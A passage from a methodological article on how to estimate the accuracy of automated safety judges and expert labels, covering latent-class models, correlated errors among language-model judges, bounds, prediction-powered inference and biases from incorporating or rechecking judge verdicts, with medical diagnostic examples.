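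With more than two labels, Dawid–Skene estimates a full error table for every rater. On a five-point scale each table has 25 cells, so estimating them takes a lot of data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured how closely combined scores from five language-model judges tracked human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Dawid–Skene reached a rank correlation of 0.555, compared with 0.521 for a plain average of the judges' scores. On random subsets of 50 summaries, the gap nearly disappeared (0.529 to 0.526). When Ahn drew 30 random panels of five judges and used 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks. Ahn's alternative uses only five numbers per judge on a five-point scale and did better on small sets, but like Dawid–Skene, it treats the judges' errors as independent.

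Radiologists use a related algorithm, STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), to combine outlines of organs or tumours. It treats each pixel as an item and estimates the probability that the pixel belongs to the organ or tumour, along with each reader's sensitivity and specificity. If every reader draws the border slightly too far out, the combined outline will also be too large, because the readers agree about the extra pixels. Similarly, if several clinicians marked the harmful passage in a chatbot conversation and all began a sentence too early, the combined passage could also start too early.

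### Two tests in two populations

Two raters' verdicts on a single set of replies aren't enough to estimate their accuracy, since they provide three free frequencies for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this in 1980 by using two populations with different prevalences, which provide six free frequencies for six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that the method assumes that the tests are conditionally independent and that each is equally accurate in both populations.

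A safety team might use replies to ordinary users as one population and replies to deliberate attacks as the other. Suppose 10% of the ordinary replies and 50% of the attack replies are unsafe, and judges A and C from the example label both sets. A's flag rate is 26 percentage points higher on the attack replies than on the ordinary ones, and C's is 34 points higher, so C separates safe from unsafe replies better. The number of replies in each set that both judges flag provides the remaining information.

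But unsafe replies to attacks may be more blatant and easier to recognise. If A catches 90% of them, compared with 70% of the unsafe replies to ordinary users, the method estimates A's sensitivity at 92.5%, which is higher than its true value in either set. The estimated prevalence of unsafe replies to ordinary users falls from 10% to 7.4%. The solution still reproduces all the observed frequencies exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

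### When two judges make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is the more worrying assumption, because automated judges often have a common origin. Suppose B is a copy of A, perhaps the same language model sold under another name, and always gives the same verdict. C's errors remain independent of theirs, and all three judges are as accurate as before.

| Flagged by | Replies | Truly unsafe | Unsafe according to the model |
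|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 128 | 126 | 128 |
| A and B only | 52 | 14 | 52 |
| C only | 92 | 54 | 0 |
| Nobody | 728 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 180 |

Under conditional independence, judges who sometimes make mistakes would sometimes disagree. A and B never disagree, so under this assumption they must always be right, and the model estimates perfect sensitivity and specificity for both. C agrees with 128 of their 180 flags and 728 of their 820 passes, so its estimated sensitivity is 71% and its estimated specificity is 89%. The model therefore rates C, the best judge, as the worst, and counts its 54 correct flags that A and B missed as false alarms.

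The model reproduces every count in the table exactly, so a test of fit can't detect the problem. Collecting more replies would only make the wrong estimates more precise. In the earlier example, a judge gained an unfair advantage by sharing errors with a fixed set of labels, but here the shared errors help create the labels.

This can happen even when one judge only partly copies another. If B repeats A's verdict on a random half of the replies and judges the rest independently, the model estimates sensitivity at 85% for A and B and 77% for C. The true figures are still 70% for A and B and 90% for C, so the ranking is reversed.

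### Can researchers model the dependence?

Defenders of latent-class models reply that researchers can test for dependence when they have more than three raters. Four raters provide 15 free frequencies, and the independence model has only nine unknowns, so researchers can check its fit. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, describes the usual approach of adding correlation terms and seeing whether the fit improves. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, and it also notes that if tests were positively correlated in general, the model would overestimate their accuracy.

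In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) compared five tests for campylobacter, a bacterial infection of the gut, in 623 patients. Three of the tests were immunological and could plausibly make the same mistakes, particularly if they detected the same bacterial proteins. Asselineau and colleagues fitted one model that treated the tests' errors as independent, one that allowed a dependence common to all five tests, and one that allowed dependence only among the three immunological tests.

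Goodness-of-fit tests rejected the independence model, which predicted that all five tests would be positive in 34 patients, but 41 patients had five positive results. A model that allowed for dependence among the immunological tests predicted 40 and fitted best overall. It estimated the sensitivity of bacterial culture, the usual reference standard, at 82% (95% interval 70% to 90%). Removing the immunological tests one at a time made no important difference.

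The best model only narrowly passed the goodness-of-fit checks, and two pairs of tests still showed signs of unexplained dependence. The data were sparse, with only 17 of the 32 possible patterns occurring, and only 10 of these in three or more patients. This made the standard significance thresholds unreliable, so Asselineau and colleagues simulated 500 datasets to judge the fit.

A model can fit the data well and still assume the wrong kind of dependence. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) and later simulations that confirmed its findings. Models with different dependence structures gave substantially different sensitivities, specificities and prevalences, and with ten or fewer tests it was usually very hard to tell statistically which structure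 was right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also cite studies in which the models all fitted well but gave different accuracies. Safety benchmarks will probably have the same problem, because few will have more than ten experts labelling every reply.

Researchers therefore need outside knowledge to choose the structure. Asselineau and colleagues relied on biology. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* compares four algorithms for finding pneumonia cases, and some of its models allow dependence between the algorithm that uses codes in the record and two of the others. Those models are Bayesian, so they also include prior beliefs about each algorithm's accuracy. For safety judges, researchers would need to know which ones share a base model, training labels or a prompt. Companies don't always disclose this, and developers who guess should report how the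 results change under other guesses.

Pepe and Janes concluded in their 2005 working paper that researchers should be cautious about using the latent-class approach, because its estimates have no basis when independence fails. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Janes and Pepe, 2007), they argue that the dependence assumptions need careful justification, which must rest partly on a clear clinical definition of the disease and on knowledge of how the test results arise.

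The definition matters because the hidden class is whatever best explains the raters' agreement. In the example with copied judges, it was "replies that A flagged". If two of three psychiatrists mark every reply without an AI reminder as unsafe, and the third looks only for likely harm, the hidden class could be "replies without a reminder". The model would then estimate a high error rate for the third psychiatrist because of the different standard, and no statistical adjustment can settle which standard the benchmark should use.

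### Asking the same language model several times

Developers often ask one language model for several verdicts on each item and treat them as separate votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether such verdicts are independent. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct. Each model gave ten verdicts per item for each of three prompts, making 52,500 verdicts in total. Human labels served as the ground truth.

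The verdicts were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on items with the same true label, N verdicts carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More verdicts would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. For one of the models, going from ten verdicts to an unlimited number would raise the effective total only from 1.12 to 1.13.

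Zhang and Martinez fitted an ordinary latent-class model that assumed independence and compared its estimates with the human labels in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. The model underestimated the judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value. When a judge gives the same answer ten times out of ten, the independence model counts that consistency as evidence of accuracy, as it did with the copied judges.

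Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, which assumes that items with the same true label can differ in how likely the judge is to accept them. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, and one extra parameter, ρ, controls how widely they vary. If k is the number of "correct" verdicts on an item and π is the share of answers that really are correct, the model is

The probability that k of N raters label a case positive is P(k) = π · BetaBin(k; N, Se·s, (1 − Se)·s) + (1 − π) · BetaBin(k; N, (1 − Sp)·s, Sp·s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, where π is the prevalence of positive cases, Se and Sp are the raters' average sensitivity and specificity, and ρ is the correlation between two raters' labels on the same case, given its true status.

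The model needs more verdicts per item. Three are enough if ρ is known. If it isn't, four provide as many free frequencies as unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because two different sets of error rates can produce exactly the same counts. Five are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.

On the balanced test set, 90% of the new model's intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value, but the intervals were too wide to be very informative, averaging 53 percentage points. In simulations fitted by a simpler method, the beta-binomial model worked well at low correlations but still underestimated the total error rate by about 10 points when the correlation ρ was 0.75 and the true rate was 25%. Four of the seven judges had correlations above 0.75 on the balanced set with the benchmark's standard prompt.

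The results also depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Judge's Youden's index | Combinations | AUC for individual items | Mean error in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points |

In seven combinations the judge did no better than chance, and the model ranked wrong answers above right ones. In all seven, the prompt left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. Safety judges usually work without a reference answer too. Zhang and Martinez don't claim that their correlations apply to other tasks or to proprietary models, but a developer can use a few labelled items to measure the correlation for any judge.

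### Combining different language models

Using several different models avoids repeating one model's verdict, but models trained on similar data may still share blind spots. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets influence one another. For judges' votes J and true label y, it is

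P(J | y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

with the second sum over pairs of judges. The h terms describe how readily each judge votes "yes", and each W term describes how strongly two judges tend to vote "yes" together. Setting every W to zero gives back conditional independence. If W is the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If W differs between them, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

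Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which the independence model assigns one label a probability of 96.8% when the correct probability is 3.8%, even though the model uses each judge's true error rates. The example is deliberately extreme. Two of the judges vote for the wrong label more often than the right one, and the pattern of votes occurs in only about one item in 400.

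They also prove that adding judges may not help. Even if each judge is better than chance, most of them may be wrong together on a fixed share of positive items. A method that assumes the judges' errors are independent treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above zero however many judges there are.

They then tested the method with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The aggregation methods learned from the judges' votes alone, and the human labels served only to measure accuracy:

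| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, independence | Ising, same W for both labels | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are good gains for a method that needs no labels. But with six judges, the most flexible version has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for the independence model, and was fitted to between 1,000 and 3,000 items. The proofs describe the best possible rule when the parameters are known, but don't guarantee that the fitting procedure will find it. For toxicity, the correct label was a vote of at least five human annotators, so the 79% measures agreement with that vote.

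### Reporting bounds

Researchers can also report the range of prevalences that the data allow instead of a single estimate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) do this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* without assuming anything about how the judges' errors depend on one another. They first show that votes alone are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that truly positive items get at least as many "yes" votes as negative ones doesn't narrow this range, because the numbers could still be equal.

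The range does narrow if labelled data show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. For a judge that flags a share f of items,

(f + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ f/a.

The upper limit holds because the judge flags at least a fraction a of the unsafe items, so there can't be more than f/a of them. The lower limit assumes as many false alarms as b allows. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a single figure but needs the exact sensitivity and specificity, while these bounds need only minimum values.

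For the copied judges, using their true accuracies as the minimums gives prevalence bounds of 13.7% to 25.7% from A and 17.9% to 24.4% from C. The prevalence must lie in both ranges, so it is between 17.9% and 24.4%. The true value is 20%, so the bounds hold even though A and B share errors.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 responses that three older language models had labelled for toxicity. Experts had judged 65.0% of the responses toxic. The method put this share between 49.7% and 70.7%, or between 46.8% and 74.4% after allowing for uncertainty about the judges' accuracy. Using only the number of "toxic" votes for each response gave a much wider range, 34.8% to 73.1%, because a vote count doesn't distinguish strong judges from weak ones. For 25% of the responses, only the two more accurate models voted "toxic", and for 1%, only the two less accurate ones did, but a count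 records two votes in both cases. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts had been kept, and the upper bound was 100%. Benchmark developers should therefore record which judge gave each verdict.

For rare behaviour, the lower bound on prevalence depends mostly on the judge's specificity. If 2% of replies are unsafe and a judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it flags about 3.6% of replies. If we know only that sensitivity and specificity are at least that high, prevalence could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4.5%. If labelled data show only that specificity is at least 96%, the lower bound drops to zero.

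Developers who only want to rank AI systems can sometimes do so with weaker assumptions. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that one judge is enough for labels with two levels if it is better than chance and makes each kind of error at the same rate on every system. With three or more levels, such as safe, borderline and unsafe, these conditions no longer guarantee the right ranking, even with unlimited data. Equal error rates are also hard to achieve. In the comparison of Gemma and Qwen described earlier, one judge was far better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for one model than for the other.

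### What a few labelled items add

Even a few independently labelled items can expose a bad latent-class model. With the copied judges, the model implied that none of the 92 replies flagged only by C were unsafe, but 54 were. An expert who labelled a random sample of 20 of those replies, without seeing the judges' verdicts, would find about 12 unsafe. To estimate the prevalence of unsafe replies, the developer would also need labels for a random sample of all the replies, since every judge may have missed the same unsafe ones.

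The latent-class model can also use labelled items. With some true labels, Zhang and Martinez's model needs only two verdicts per item and no longer requires the assumption that the judge is better than chance. When they revealed the labels of 10% of items, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points for judges that were better than chance, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points for the others. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose labelled sets with nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole sample, and that share would vary more in a random sample.

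The extra labels did not help the model sort individual items. For judges better than chance, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.75, because the model sometimes got the direction of the judge's errors wrong when it had few labels. Labels on other items add little information about a particular reply if the judge's verdicts on that reply are uninformative. A developer who needs a correct label for each item would do better to improve the judge or ask more experts.

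If the aim is only to estimate how often a model behaves unsafely, there is a method that makes no assumptions about the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a judge's verdicts on many replies and experts' labels on a random sample:

estimate = judge's flag rate on the unlabelled replies + (experts' unsafe rate − judge's flag rate), with the difference measured on the labelled sample.

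Suppose judge C flags 22.1% of 10,000 unlabelled replies as unsafe. In a separate random sample of 500 replies, experts mark 20% as unsafe and C flags 22%. The estimated unsafe rate is 22.1 + (20 − 22) = 20.1%. The margin of error is about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±3.5 using the experts' 500 labels alone. Strange or correlated errors by the judge would widen the margin but wouldn't bias the estimate.

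When unsafe replies are rare, the method can be less precise than using the experts' labels alone. With the same numbers of replies, a true rate of 2%, and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the margin is about ±1.4 points, compared with ±1.2 without the judge. The judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++, the variant described earlier, reduces this problem.

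Zhang and Martinez compared prediction-powered inference with their own latent-class model on simulated data in which 10% of items had labels. Both methods gave approximately unbiased estimates, even when the judge was worse than chance, and the latent-class model had the smaller average error. They still recommend prediction-powered inference for estimating a rate from a random labelled sample, because it relies on fewer assumptions. They would use the latent-class model when researchers also need the judge's error rates or a probability for each item.

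Both methods treat the experts' labels as correct. Zhang and Martinez checked items on which their judges disagreed and found some whose published label was hard to settle. They suggest extending the model to treat human labels as another imperfect measurement. Like the random audits described earlier, prediction-powered inference does not correct the experts' errors.

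## Labels made with sight of the system being tested

Experts' labels are a fair test of an automated judge only if the judge had no part in making them. Incorporation bias arises when the result of the index test, here the judge's verdict, helps decide the gold label. A judge can influence its own gold labels in three ways. Researchers may count its verdict as a vote, show it to the experts before they label, or use it to choose which labels the experts recheck.

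One invented benchmark can illustrate all three. It has 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the first labels have 80% and 98%, and their errors are independent:

| Judge | First label | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 72 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 18 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8 | 17 |
| Safe | Safe | 2 | 838 |

The judge has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 93% against the first labels, as in the earlier worked case. Its verdicts differ from those labels on 87 replies.

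### Counting the judge's vote

Suppose a second person, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, also labels the replies, and the judge's verdict breaks the ties. The two people disagree on about 67 replies. The judge's verdict becomes the gold label for each of these, so the judge is scored as correct on all of them. A judge that guessed at random would also get a perfect score on these replies, although it would be right on only about half of them.

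In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of the same name, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of circularity. The study compared commercial software with 11 radiologists on X-rays from 50 dogs and cats. It labelled each finding normal or abnormal using the median opinion of the radiologists who had read the case, fewer than six on average, together with the software's opinion.

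The objection is sound, but the software's vote may not have changed much. It was one of about six or seven votes, so it could decide only close cases. The radiologists' votes counted too, so they were also scored against a consensus they had helped to make. Even with its vote counted, the software's sensitivity was only 69%.

The study also used the software's opinion to sort findings into clear and ambiguous ones, which is harder to defend. It sorted them by how much the observers disagreed, and it counted the software as an observer. If the software misread a finding that every radiologist found easy, its mistake made the finding look more ambiguous. Joslyn and colleagues therefore distrust the study's claim that the software beat the median radiologist in both groups.

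The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against evaluating a new test by comparing it with a procedure that uses the new test's own result. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) says such a procedure will probably be biased in the new test's favour.

### Showing experts the output first

An expert who sees the judge's verdict before labelling may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the labellers in the example adopt the judge's verdict on half of the 87 disagreements, regardless of who is right. The judge's measured sensitivity rises from 74% to 89% and its specificity from 93% to 96%. But the number of wrong labels also rises, from 38 to about 46, because the labellers give up more correct labels than wrong ones. The judge's scores therefore look much closer to the truth even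 though the benchmark's labels are less accurate.

Badahman, Alsobhi and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Accuracy of a Patient-Facing Clinical Decision Support System*, asked ten experts to review back pain diagnoses made by software called Therapha. The experts read the software's summaries of ten patients' histories, gave their own diagnoses, and rated whether they agreed with the software's. For each patient, at least nine experts agreed with the software, but MRI scans contradicted it on two patients. One had no significant disc disease, although all ten experts had accepted a diagnosis that included a herniated disc. The other had a cyst. The software would score ten out of ten if graded against the experts' judgments, but eight out of ten if graded against the scans.

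This doesn't prove that the software's diagnosis anchored the experts. The two patients' symptoms suggested a disc problem, and the experts had no scan to correct that impression. Badahman and colleagues also had no comparison group that read the histories without seeing the diagnosis.

More direct evidence comes from the 2026 study of knee X-rays described earlier, in which untrained high-school students answered before and after seeing a classifier's advice. They changed about 7% of their answers on the 27 images that the expert panel could classify and 12% on the 23 that it could not. Part of this gap may arise because the advice contradicted them more often on the unclear images. Clinicians may be harder to sway than students, but if they behave at all similarly, the judge's verdict will have the most influence on the disputed items, where independent labels matter most.

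Developers can measure anchoring by randomly showing labellers the judge's real verdict, the opposite verdict or none. If labellers flag the same reply more often after seeing "unsafe" than after seeing "safe", the verdict has affected their labels. NuCLS, a dataset of cell nuclei in breast cancer, includes labels made with and without an algorithm's suggestions, which allows a similar comparison.

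### Rechecking only the disagreements

In discrepant resolution, researchers recheck only the items on which the index test and the first reference labels disagree. In the example, experts recheck 87 replies. If they make no mistakes, they relabel 18 as unsafe and 17 as safe, and leave the other 52 unchanged. The benchmark now has 99 replies labelled unsafe. The judge flagged 91 of them, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 92%, much closer to the true 90% than the original 74%.

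Reviewing just the disputed labels works this well only because the judge and the labellers rarely miss the same reply. Suppose instead that the 10 unsafe replies the judge misses are all among the 20 that the labellers missed. The judge and the labellers both mark these 10 as safe, so the experts never review them. After the experts correct every disputed label, the judge's measured sensitivity is 100%.

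| Gold labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 74% | 93% |
| Labellers give way on half the disputes | 89% | 96% |
| Perfect recheck of the disputes | 92% | 95% |
| Perfect recheck, all the judge's misses shared | 100% | 95% |
| The truth | 90% | 95% |

Discrepant resolution assumes a label is correct whenever the judge agrees with it. A recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the judge's agreement with the labels can only rise or stay the same. As the FDA points out, even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise agreement. Tossing a coin for each of the 87 disputes would, on average, have the same effect as labellers accepting the judge's answer half the time.

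The result also depends on which disputes the researchers recheck. If they recheck only the judge's 62 apparent false alarms, its measured sensitivity rises to just 78%, because 17 safe replies with wrong labels still count as misses. If they recheck only its 25 apparent misses, it rises to 90%.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Microbiologists argued about this method in the 1990s. New tests that amplify the DNA of chlamydia bacteria could find infections that culture had missed, but these infections counted as false positives, as with the melioidosis test. Researchers therefore retested the disputed samples with a third test and recalculated the new tests' accuracy.

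In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in the *Lancet*, Hadgu (1996) argued that the recalculated figures are too high even if the third test is perfect, and that researchers should stop using the method. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) continued the debate in the same journal with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. The case for the method was that it might be less misleading than leaving errors in the reference uncorrected. Those errors usually make a new test look worse than it is, and discrepant resolution makes it look better, so the two biases might roughly cancel out.

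Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, concluded that neither side was right in general, because either the original or the recalculated figure can be closer to the truth. The invented benchmark supports the defenders as long as the errors are independent, but a worked example from the FDA supports the critics. In the FDA example, 51 of 220 patients have a condition, and a new test detects 44 of them, a true sensitivity of 86%. Its sensitivity appears to be 91% when measured against an imperfect older test, and 98% after a perfect recheck of the nine patients on whom the tests disagree. The recheck leaves out the 211 patients on whom the tests agree, but both tests are wrong about seven of them, including six who have the condition.

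Researchers can't tell which situation they are in without checking some of the results on which the tests agree, and discrepant resolution doesn't check any of them. This defeats the defenders' claim that the biases cancel, because they would need to know how many errors the tests share.

The FDA calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" and recommends publishing the original table of results. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against the method. Researchers have kept using it anyway. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, the recheck raised the measured specificity of a laboratory's own test from 88.6% to 93.6%. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* reports a sensitivity of 99.4% on cervical samples "after discrepant resolution",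 although DNA sequencing had supported the new test on only 19 of the 32 disputed samples.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a better practice. Its researchers retested disputed samples when they had enough material and published the results, but did not use them to recalculate the test's accuracy. Readers can then see why the tests disagreed without mistaking the retests for a new reference standard.

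### Disputed scans and single graders

Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, tested commercial software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on 3,316 CT scans. The software and the original radiology report agreed on 3,221 scans, and the researchers took those results as correct without rechecking them. Two doctors independently reviewed the other 95 with access to the report and the software's output, and a third doctor with the same access settled their disagreements.

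The software's sensitivity was 96.8%, compared with 91.6% for the original reports. The reviewers confirmed 60 of the 62 clots that only the software had found, and 23 of the 32 that only the radiologist had found. (The published counts do not account for one of the 95 scans.) Of the 60 clots that the radiologists had missed, 46 were in small, subsegmental arteries, where readers often disagree. A mark from the software could easily sway a reviewer's decision about such a faint spot. But the software may also have been right, and the original report could have swayed the reviewers the other way. A blind review of the same 95 scans would have removed most of this doubt with little extra work.

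Langius-Wiffen and colleagues argue that clots missed by both the software and the radiologist would not have affected the comparison. Such misses would not change which of the two is more sensitive, since they lower both sensitivities. But if 1% of the 2,588 scans that both called negative contained a clot, the sensitivities would fall to about 93% and 88%. The argument also doesn't cover the reviewers' access to the software's output.

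*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Of the 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 29 had one grader, 43 had two and 41 had three or more. The studies did not specify the number for the rest. Some single-grader studies rechecked only the images on which the grader and the AI disagreed, though the review doesn't give a count.

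This shortcut is tempting when there is only one grader, because no second grader can disagree and prompt another look. With two graders, researchers can recheck the images on which the two disagree, without using the AI to choose them.

### A blind recheck of safety labels

*AI Security Leaderboard* shows how much blinding can achieve in a safety evaluation. Five members of the organisation's testing team, none of them subject specialists, first labelled the same ten responses, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. They then divided 600 responses among themselves. A second person independently labelled a separate copy of 120 of these, and the kappa was 0.80. With about 43% of responses labelled harmful, this means the two labels differed on roughly one response in ten.

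The blind recheck described earlier changed 18 of the 84 disputed labels. The evaluator's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, its false-alarm rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%, and its overall agreement with the labels rose from 86% to 89%.

Blinding kept the reviewers from deferring to the evaluator, but the evaluator's verdicts still determined which labels they rechecked. They did not recheck the other 516 labels, including those for 330 responses that both the evaluator and the first labeller had considered harmless. If 16 of these responses (5%) were harmful, the miss rate would return to 28%. The 120 second labels could have given a first estimate of such errors, but the researchers used them only to measure agreement.

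The tau2-bench annotators avoided this problem because they never saw the automated evaluators' verdicts and reopened conversations only when they disagreed with each other. When people and the evaluator make the same mistake because they follow the same flawed criteria, neither form of blinding removes it.

### Checking a sample of the agreed labels

To find shared errors, researchers have to recheck some of the agreed items too. Hawkins and colleagues give a method that doesn't require rechecking them all. Researchers sort the items into the four combinations of verdict and first label, recheck a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of each group:

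sensitivity = (P₁₁r₁₁ + P₁₂r₁₂) / (P₁₁r₁₁ + P₁₂r₁₂ + P₂₁r₂₁ + P₂₂r₂₂)

P is a group's share of all items, and r is the share of its rechecked items that are truly unsafe. The first subscript is the judge's verdict and the second is the initial label, where 1 means unsafe and 2 means safe.

In an invented example, a test has a sensitivity of 90% when measured against an imperfect reference on 3,000 samples. Perfect rechecks of 200 samples from each of four groups give an estimated true sensitivity of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. That is 800 rechecks in total, whereas a simple random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

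The method will also usually show that the judge with an apparent sensitivity of 100% misses some unsafe replies. That judge and the first labels agreed that 848 replies were safe, but 10 of them were unsafe. Suppose experts recheck a random quarter of the 848, along with all the replies outside the 848. On average, the random quarter will contain two or three of the unsafe replies, and each counts as four in the estimate. The estimated sensitivity will usually be near 90%, but it is imprecise. It is 96% if the experts find one unsafe reply in the random quarter and 82% if they find five. There is about a 6% chance that they find none, in which case the estimate is 100% again.

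Finding no errors in a sample therefore limits how common shared errors could be, but doesn't rule them out. If the embolism researchers had rechecked 300 of their 2,588 agreed negatives and found no clots, up to about 1% of the agreed negatives could still have contained one. The software's sensitivity could then have been as low as 93%.

The weights matter whenever the judge's verdict affects an item's chance of selection. *AI Security Leaderboard* chose 400 of its 600 responses so that similar numbers had been flagged and passed by the evaluator. After the recheck, 188 of the 194 flagged responses and 58 of the 206 passed ones counted as harmful. The published miss rate of 23.6% is the unweighted share of these 246 harmful responses that the evaluator passed. If the evaluator flagged only a fifth of the full pool from which the 400 were drawn, the weighted miss rate would be about 54%.

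Developers can recheck doubtful items more often, such as agreed replies that a labeller found difficult or that a different judge flagged, as long as every item has a known chance of being selected.

The FDA says unbiased estimates also require the recheck to use a true reference standard. A second panel of clinicians rarely meets that condition. Developers who use such a panel can still report how often the judge agrees with it, but they should call the result agreement rather than accuracy.

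## Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

Adjudication, voting and Delphi rounds all end with one label per item, even when the experts remain divided. A developer can instead keep every expert's label and score an AI system against all of them. Six skin pathologists reviewed 73 cases for *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, a study of software that distinguishes a skin cancer from a common wart. All six agreed on 43 cases but split three to three on five, so a majority vote would have given those five no label. A four-to-two vote produces a label, but that label looks the same as one from a unanimous vote.

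### The case for keeping every label

People who want to keep all the labels argue that disagreement between qualified experts often comes from the item itself. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, call it "irreducible" uncertainty and would score a system against the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give each label. On this view, a reply that 60% of clinicians call unsafe differs from one that all of them call unsafe, and recording both as "unsafe" loses that difference.

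Gitau argues that a medical AI system is right only if it is suitably uncertain about ambiguous cases. Scoring against a single label can't reward that uncertainty. If the gold label is "unsafe", a judge that puts the chance of "unsafe" at 60% scores worse than one that puts it at 100%, even if exactly 60% of clinicians would choose that label.

Tao and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation. For one group of items, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. They followed the standard practice of using majority labels to adjust a classifier's confidence. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when they measured accuracy against majority labels. But it increased the gap from 6.3 to 9.6 points when they measured accuracy against labels drawn from the annotators' full range of opinion.

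Single labels can also make a weak system look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. If 95% of experts would choose the majority label on a yes-or-no item, another expert will match that label 95% of the time and a coin toss will match it 50% of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points. If only 60% would choose it, the gap shrinks to 10 points.

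Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, of 0.98 on the unanimous X-rays. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.72, slightly below the average of 0.76 for the four models tested.

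*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports a similar narrowing for skin conditions. In one dataset, dermatologists led the AI by 10 points on cases where a panel of three had agreed, but had no lead where the panel had completely disagreed. In another dataset, their lead fell from 23 points to 11.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This keeps disputed items in the benchmark and shows differences on the clear ones. But a few votes give only a rough estimate of how much a profession agrees. If 80% of radiologists would give a certain label, five chosen at random will all agree about a third of the time.

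### Two kinds of uncertainty

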